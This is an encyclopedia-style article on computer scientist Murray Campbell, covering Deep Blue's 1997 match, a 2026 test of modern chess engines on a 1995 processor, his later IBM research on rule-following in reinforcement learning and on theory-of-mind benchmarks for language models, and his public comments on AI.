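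Another theory is that a bug unsettled Kasparov. The statistician Nate Silver published this theory in *The Signal and the Noise* after interviewing Campbell, and a 2012 press report reposted by Chess Daily News confused the bug with the refined move from game 2. Campbell told IDG News Service that the bug appeared at the end of game 1, when Deep Blue was already losing. Deep Blue ran out of time in an unusual way and played a random move, which was so bad that the team resigned after Kasparov's reply. The team had seen the bug months earlier and fixed four of the five ways it could occur. The bug did not appear in game 2, and the team fixed the last of the five after that game.

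Campbell confirmed the bug but called its supposed effect on Kasparov "just speculation". Kasparov said a week after the match that game 2 had left a scar and damaged his concentration.

### How well the choices worked

The team put knowledge ahead of speed, which left a lot of computing power unused. Each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so 480 chips could in theory have searched about a billion. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu later estimated the full machine's parallel efficiency at about 8 to 12 percent, which is equivalent to roughly 38 to 58 chips working with no losses.

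Hsu thought that more work on the software could have made Deep Blue two to four times faster, but the team spent the time on chess knowledge. The team also acknowledged that more pruning might have helped. The 1997 chip could skip some irrelevant moves near the end of its search, but the team did not use null-move pruning.

The team's priorities were still reasonable, given how they had lost in 1996. By the rule of thumb from earlier machines, doubling the speed added about 100 rating points, but more speed would not have removed a weakness Kasparov already knew how to exploit. Campbell said in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* that Kasparov could not use the same tricks in 1997. Six games are too few to separate the effect of the new knowledge from the effects of faster hardware and Kasparov's own mistakes.

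### A modern engine on a 1995 processor

In November 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, tested how much a chess program could do without special hardware. In *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov* (2026), Carlini ran modern programs on a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, a processor released in 1995, with 64 MB of memory. Language models wrote the code. The baseline was Crafty, a competitive program from 1996.

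| Program | Processor | Rating at 1 second per move | Rating at 10 seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty, 1996 version | Pentium Pro | 1,999 | 2,383 |
| Crafty, 1996 version | Modern Ryzen 7 | 2,614 | not given |
| Crafty with modern methods | Pentium Pro | 2,718 | 2,974 |
| Stockfish, adapted to the Pentium Pro | Pentium Pro | 2,846 | 3,109 |

At one second per move, the modern processor made Crafty about 615 points stronger, while modern methods on the old processor added about 720.

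Stockfish reached 3,180, plus or minus 80, at 30 seconds per move. Running enough games at Kasparov's time limits would have taken too long, so Carlini extrapolated. Tripling the time from 10 to 30 seconds had added about 70 points. A classical game allows about six minutes per move, counting the opponent's time, which is a little more than two further triplings. That gave about 3,350, which Carlini lowered to 3,300 to allow for diminishing returns.

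The conclusion does not depend on the extrapolation. Even at 3,180, the program would be 380 points above a player rated 2,800, with an expected score of about 90 percent. This assumes that ratings for programs and people are comparable, but the margin is large. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* also supports the conclusion, with an earlier estimate of about 3,000 for Stockfish 8 on hardware of 1997 speed.

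The Polish technology site PurePC covered the test in *IBM wydał miliony na Deep Blue* (2026), with the headline claim that a 1995 Pentium Pro would have been enough. That is true only with programming methods that the Deep Blue team did not have. One is late move reductions, which reduce the search depth for moves that come late in a well-ordered list. Another, correction history, adjusts the evaluation according to how far it was off in similar positions earlier in the search. The third, NNUE, replaces a handwritten evaluation function with a small neural network that runs quickly on an ordinary processor. Training on very large numbers of positions sets the network's values, which automates most of the work that Campbell and Benjamin did by hand.

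## Honours, later research and public statements on AI

### Prizes and fellowships

The computer scientist Edward Fredkin established the Fredkin Prize in 1980, according to Peterson's *Silicon Champions of the Game* (1997). Campbell, Hsu and Hoane received the $100,000 prize in July 1997, less than three months after the match.

Campbell had already been on a team that won a smaller Fredkin award. Time reported that Deep Thought had won the $10,000 intermediate prize for the first computer to achieve a grandmaster rating. The Computer History Museum's photograph *Deep Thought team with Fredkin Intermediate Prize* (1988) shows him with Hsu, Anantharaman, Mike Browne and Andreas Nowatzyk.

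Deep Thought's results that year were uneven. *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize* (Berliner, 1989) reports that Deep Thought tied for second in May in a field of more than 20 masters, ahead of HiTech and ChipTest. At the US Open in August, hardware and software bugs held it to a tie for eighteenth place, though it beat Igor Ivanov, an international master reputed to be as strong as an average grandmaster. It tied for first with the British grandmaster Tony Miles at the California tournament where it defeated Larsen.

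Also in 1997, Campbell received Carnegie Mellon's Allen Newell medal for research excellence. The citation covered his work on HiTech and Deep Thought as well as Deep Blue. The Association for Computing Machinery made him a Distinguished Member in 2008.

In 2012 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence elected Campbell a fellow, citing his contributions to computer game-playing, especially chess, and the resulting "improvement in public awareness of the AI endeavor". According to a biography on the website Science and Film, he has also won eight computer chess championships. This total matches seven North American titles won with HiTech, ChipTest and Deep Thought between 1985 and 1994, plus Deep Thought's world title in 1989.

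### IBM posts after chess

After Deep Blue, Campbell worked mostly on business problems until about 2016. Some of the dates below are approximate because several of the biographies that describe this work are undated.

| Date | Post or group at IBM | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Probably around 2005 | Manager, Deep Computing in Commerce | Computing for commerce |
| Around 2007 | Manager, Intelligent Information Analysis | Early warnings from sensor data; multimedia search |
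| 2012 | Senior manager, Business Analytics and Mathematical Sciences | Business analytics |
| 2016 | Senior manager, Cognitive Computing | Systems that hold conversations |
| 2017 | AI Foundations | Neural networks that can explain themselves |
| 2022 | Distinguished Research Scientist, IBM Research AI | More general AI systems |

Campbell's early-warning work involved looking for unusual patterns in streams of data. According to a staff page at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, where he was adjunct faculty and gave a talk in February 2007, his group was helping a major oil company install the technology on many wells. He had previously worked on surveillance of disease outbreaks and financial data. At some point he also managed a project that applied machine learning, forecasting and optimisation to workforce planning.

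IBM Research's *People* page lists him as a Distinguished Research Scientist in AI Foundations. According to The Org, he works on the systematic evaluation of AI systems and their reasoning. Neither page is dated, so neither confirms that he still held the post in late 2026.

### Teaching a Pac-Man program a rule by example

Campbell was seventh of the nine authors listed on *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018). The paper describes an attempt to use examples to teach a program a rule of acceptable behaviour. A program that learns to maximise a score may break such rules, and many of them are harder to write down than the rules of chess, which Deep Blue's builders could write directly into the machine.

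They used a small version of Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Each dot earned 10 points, winning earned 500, and each step deducted 1. If the player hit a ghost, the game ended and the player lost 500 points. Two special capsules let the player eat ghosts for a short time, at 200 points each. The rule was not to eat ghosts, so obeying it meant giving up points. The highest possible score was about 2,170 if the player ate ghosts and 1,370 if not.

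The system had three parts:

1. One policy, meaning a way of choosing an action in each situation, came from ordinary reinforcement learning. The program played the game and learned which actions earned the most points.
2. A second policy came from 100 demonstrations of play that avoided eating ghosts. Inverse reinforcement learning worked backwards from this behaviour to a set of rewards that would explain it. The program then learned a policy from those rewards.
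3. An orchestrator decided at every step which of the two policies to follow. It was a contextual bandit, a method for choosing repeatedly among a few options when the best one depends on the situation.

The orchestrator learned from a reward that combined both aims:

r = λ(r<sub>C</sub> + γV<sub>C</sub>) + (1 − λ)(r<sub>R</sub> + γV<sub>R</sub>)

Here r<sub>C</sub> is the immediate reward under the learned rule, and r<sub>R</sub> is the immediate reward in game points. V<sub>C</sub> and V<sub>R</sub> are the corresponding estimates of future reward, and γ discounts the future. The user sets λ, the weight on obeying the rule, anywhere from 0 to 1.

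The points-only policy averaged 1,676 points over 100 games. The rule-following policy averaged 1,269 and ate about three ghosts per 100 games.

Combining the two made the program's behaviour change abruptly. It ate many ghosts with λ at 0.215 or below and almost none above 0.22. After rescaling, eating a ghost carried a penalty of about 930 under the learned rule and a reward of 200 in the game. These immediate effects cancel out when 930λ = 200(1 − λ), which gives a rough threshold of λ ≈ 0.18. The orchestrator also counted future rewards, which probably explains why the real threshold was slightly higher.

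At moderate values of λ, the orchestrator learned to use the rule-following policy whenever a ghost was edible and the points-only policy the rest of the time, when there was no way to break the rule. An observer could see which policy was in control at each step, but not why that policy chose a particular move.

The experiment was much easier than the problem that motivated it. The demonstrations came from a program that the researchers had trained with a 1,000-point penalty for eating ghosts and that moved at random 3 percent of the time to imitate human error. The researchers also specified which events the learning system should consider, including eating ghosts, and gave the orchestrator the distance to the nearest edible ghost. Outside a game, it may be that nobody knows which features matter, and demonstrators may follow different versions of a rule. The sharp threshold is another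 practical difficulty, because a user who sets λ slightly too low gets almost no protection.

### Whether language models act on what they predict

Campbell was the last of seven authors on a later paper about testing language models for theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. In the classic Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a toy away and leaves, Anne moves it, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. Researchers have given language models many written tests of this kind.

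In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2024), Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues argued that most of these benchmarks measure the wrong thing. They distinguished literal theory of mind, which is predicting what someone will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to that person. People who can predict what someone will do usually use that prediction when they act, but a language model may not.

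To measure the second ability, they used regret, the reward a player loses by not responding in the best way. Over T rounds, the regret per round is

(1/T) × Σ(r*<sub>t</sub> − r<sub>t</sub>)

where r*<sub>t</sub> is the reward from the best response in round t and r<sub>t</sub> is the reward the player actually got.

In the simplest experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win earned 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, a player who always chooses paper earns 1 per round and has no regret. A player who mixes the three moves evenly earns 0 on average, so the regret is 1 per round.

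| Player | Correct predictions | Regret from acting on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Llama 2 predicted its opponent's move in rock-paper-scissors almost every time, yet scored about as well as a player choosing at random. Choosing each move at random with equal probability is the game's equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit. Like the minimax method in a chess program, it is designed for play against the strongest possible opponent. Against an opponent that always plays rock, it wins only a third of rounds on average, while always playing paper would win every round.

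Better prompts helped but did not close the gap. Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B the opponent's next move, and its regret was still 0.238, almost three times that of the simple program. This somewhat weakens the link to theory of mind, because a player who knows the opponent's next move doesn't need to model the opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate, the model did much better when given either the payoffs or the history of play than when given both. The researchers concluded that reasoning over long inputs was a large part of the problem.

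By contrast, the DeepSeek model, trained to reason before answering, won nearly every round but was much worse at predicting its opponent. Its success also depended on the game. Against partners that responded to its earlier moves, its regret was 0.045 in a coordination game but 4.789 in the prisoner's dilemma, where the simple program's regret was 0.248.

Riemer and colleagues accepted that prediction alone can be enough when an AI system only advises a person who makes the decision. They also recognised that people may not want a system to adapt to them if it could use that ability to exploit them, and supported safeguards for such cases.

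Their results show that a model can predict well and still act badly, so a high score on a written test is doubtful evidence of social skill. They do not show how often this happens in ordinary conversations, or in the much stronger models of late 2026. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) raises a related doubt about the tests, since small models in that study reached high accuracy after training even though their written reasoning had become short and less meaningful. The idea of functional theory of mind has since spread, and *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) cites both the position paper and EnactToM, a benchmark that tests it in embodied agents.

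### Deep Blue and intelligence

By the time of the Kasparov matches, Campbell had published a chapter in the book *HAL's Legacy* comparing Deep Blue with HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, according to Dr. Dobb's. The film also affected how IBM described Deep Blue. Campbell said in 2022 that the company often used terms such as "data analytics" instead of "AI" because people had concerns about AI, although Deep Blue was an AI system.

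Campbell did not think Deep Blue was intelligent. In 2005 he told Spicer that intelligence requires broad knowledge, while Deep Blue was extraordinarily good at one well-defined problem. A grandmaster could adapt to a slight change in how pawns move, but the same change would break Deep Blue, and the fix might require new hardware. His favourite cartoon on the subject showed Deep Blue thinking about chess pieces while Kasparov thought about pulling out its plug.

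In the same interview, Campbell named language, knowledge of the world and common sense as the next great challenges, and expected amazing progress on them within 20 years. His prediction came true with the language models of the early 2020s. He was more cautious about chess, where he thought it would be possible but hard for a program to pass a rating of 3,000. In Carlini's 2026 test, a program running on a processor from 1995 passed that rating.

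### People, machines and explanations

In 2016 and 2017, Campbell's main theme was that people and computers do better together than alone. He told New, in *5 Q’s for Murray Campbell, Distinguished Research Staff Member at IBM*, that people need to understand a system's reasoning to decide when to overrule it. His example in Scientific American was medicine, where a system might draw on a recent clinical trial that a doctor had missed, while the doctor would notice things about the patient that were not in the data.

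Campbell said at the time that this was "definitely true in chess". By November 2022 he had changed his mind about chess. He described four phases in the development of AI, as IoT World Today's *Knowledge gaps, inaccuracies remain a weak spot for AI* reported:

1. The computer is too weak to help a strong human.
2. It does some things well, but people are better overall and stay in charge.
3. It is very good but has gaps, and people can still improve its results.
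4. People can hardly improve its results at all.

He put chess in the fourth phase. People still write chess engines and decide how to train them, but they can add little to a top engine's choice of move. A partnership between people and machines that works at one stage of a technology may not last.

Campbell suggested in 2017 that developers might train neural networks on examples of good explanations. But a language model can give a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, a problem discussed in the paper he co-wrote with Riemer and others. Training on good examples could therefore make explanations more persuasive without making them more accurate. Human experts are an imperfect standard too. Campbell recalled in 2005 that the grandmasters on the Deep Blue team had struggled to put their intuition into terms the programmers could use.

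### Board games after AlphaZero

In December 2018 Campbell wrote a commentary for the journal *Science*, "Mastering board games", to accompany a paper on AlphaZero. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave this program only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and it learned each game by playing against itself. SiliconANGLE (2018) reported that it overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training.

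Campbell wrote that the work had "closed a multi-decade chapter in AI research" and that researchers needed a new generation of games. In Popular Science's *When it comes to board games, humans don’t stand a chance*, he said that board games had served the field well because they let researchers explore techniques such as those in AlphaZero. In a more reserved comment quoted by Fortune (2018), Kasparov said that explainability was still a problem and that chess coaches would keep their jobs for now.

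The first half of Campbell's judgement holds up well, since neural networks have replaced most handwritten chess knowledge. ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) overstates the change by saying that all modern chess engines are based on AlphaZero, as Stockfish still relies on alpha-beta search. The call for new games proved less important, because the next large advance came from models that learned from text. Games have kept a smaller role as tests, and Riemer and colleagues recommended cooperative ones such as Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own.

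### The predictions of 2022

In May 2022 Campbell told AI Business that he saw no reason in principle why computers could not learn, act and think as flexibly as people. He expected this to take decades, with some progress in the next ten years. He also hoped that combining neural networks with symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules, would fill gaps in AI's common sense and strategic thinking.

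In early November, weeks before ChatGPT came out, he appeared with Kasparov at a conference in Austin and said that AI systems were mostly "as narrow now as they were in 1997", though large language models had begun to change that. His description was soon out of date. By late 2026 a single general model could hold a conversation, write software and prove mathematical theorems. His forecast of decades now looks too cautious, but it is hard to judge precisely because the article treats human-level flexibility and superhuman intelligence as the same thing.

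His comments on programming were less consistent. IoT World Today reported that he placed software engineering in the first of his four phases, although he described computers as already useful to programmers, which fits the second phase better. He expected tools such as Copilot, which suggests short pieces of code, to keep making programmers more productive for years. At the same event he told Baker that AI systems could be developing people's software "next year". That prediction was too early for most software in 2023, but right about the direction. Language models wrote the code for Carlini's chess experiment three years after that.

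Campbell's main worry in Austin was that even capable systems would have gaps that people could detect but the systems could not. He pointed to new research in which a very simple program beat a proficient Go program by exploiting such a gap. The rock, paper, scissors results two years later were another example, since any child would know to play paper against an opponent that always played rock.

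That concern about reliability is the closest Campbell comes to discussing AI risk in these interviews. He gives no view in them on regulation or catastrophic risk. Kasparov was more direct in Austin, where he said he was very sceptical of doomsday predictions. He remained optimistic in *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I’m Still Rooting for AI* (2026), which calls for a positive vision of the technology in democratic countries.
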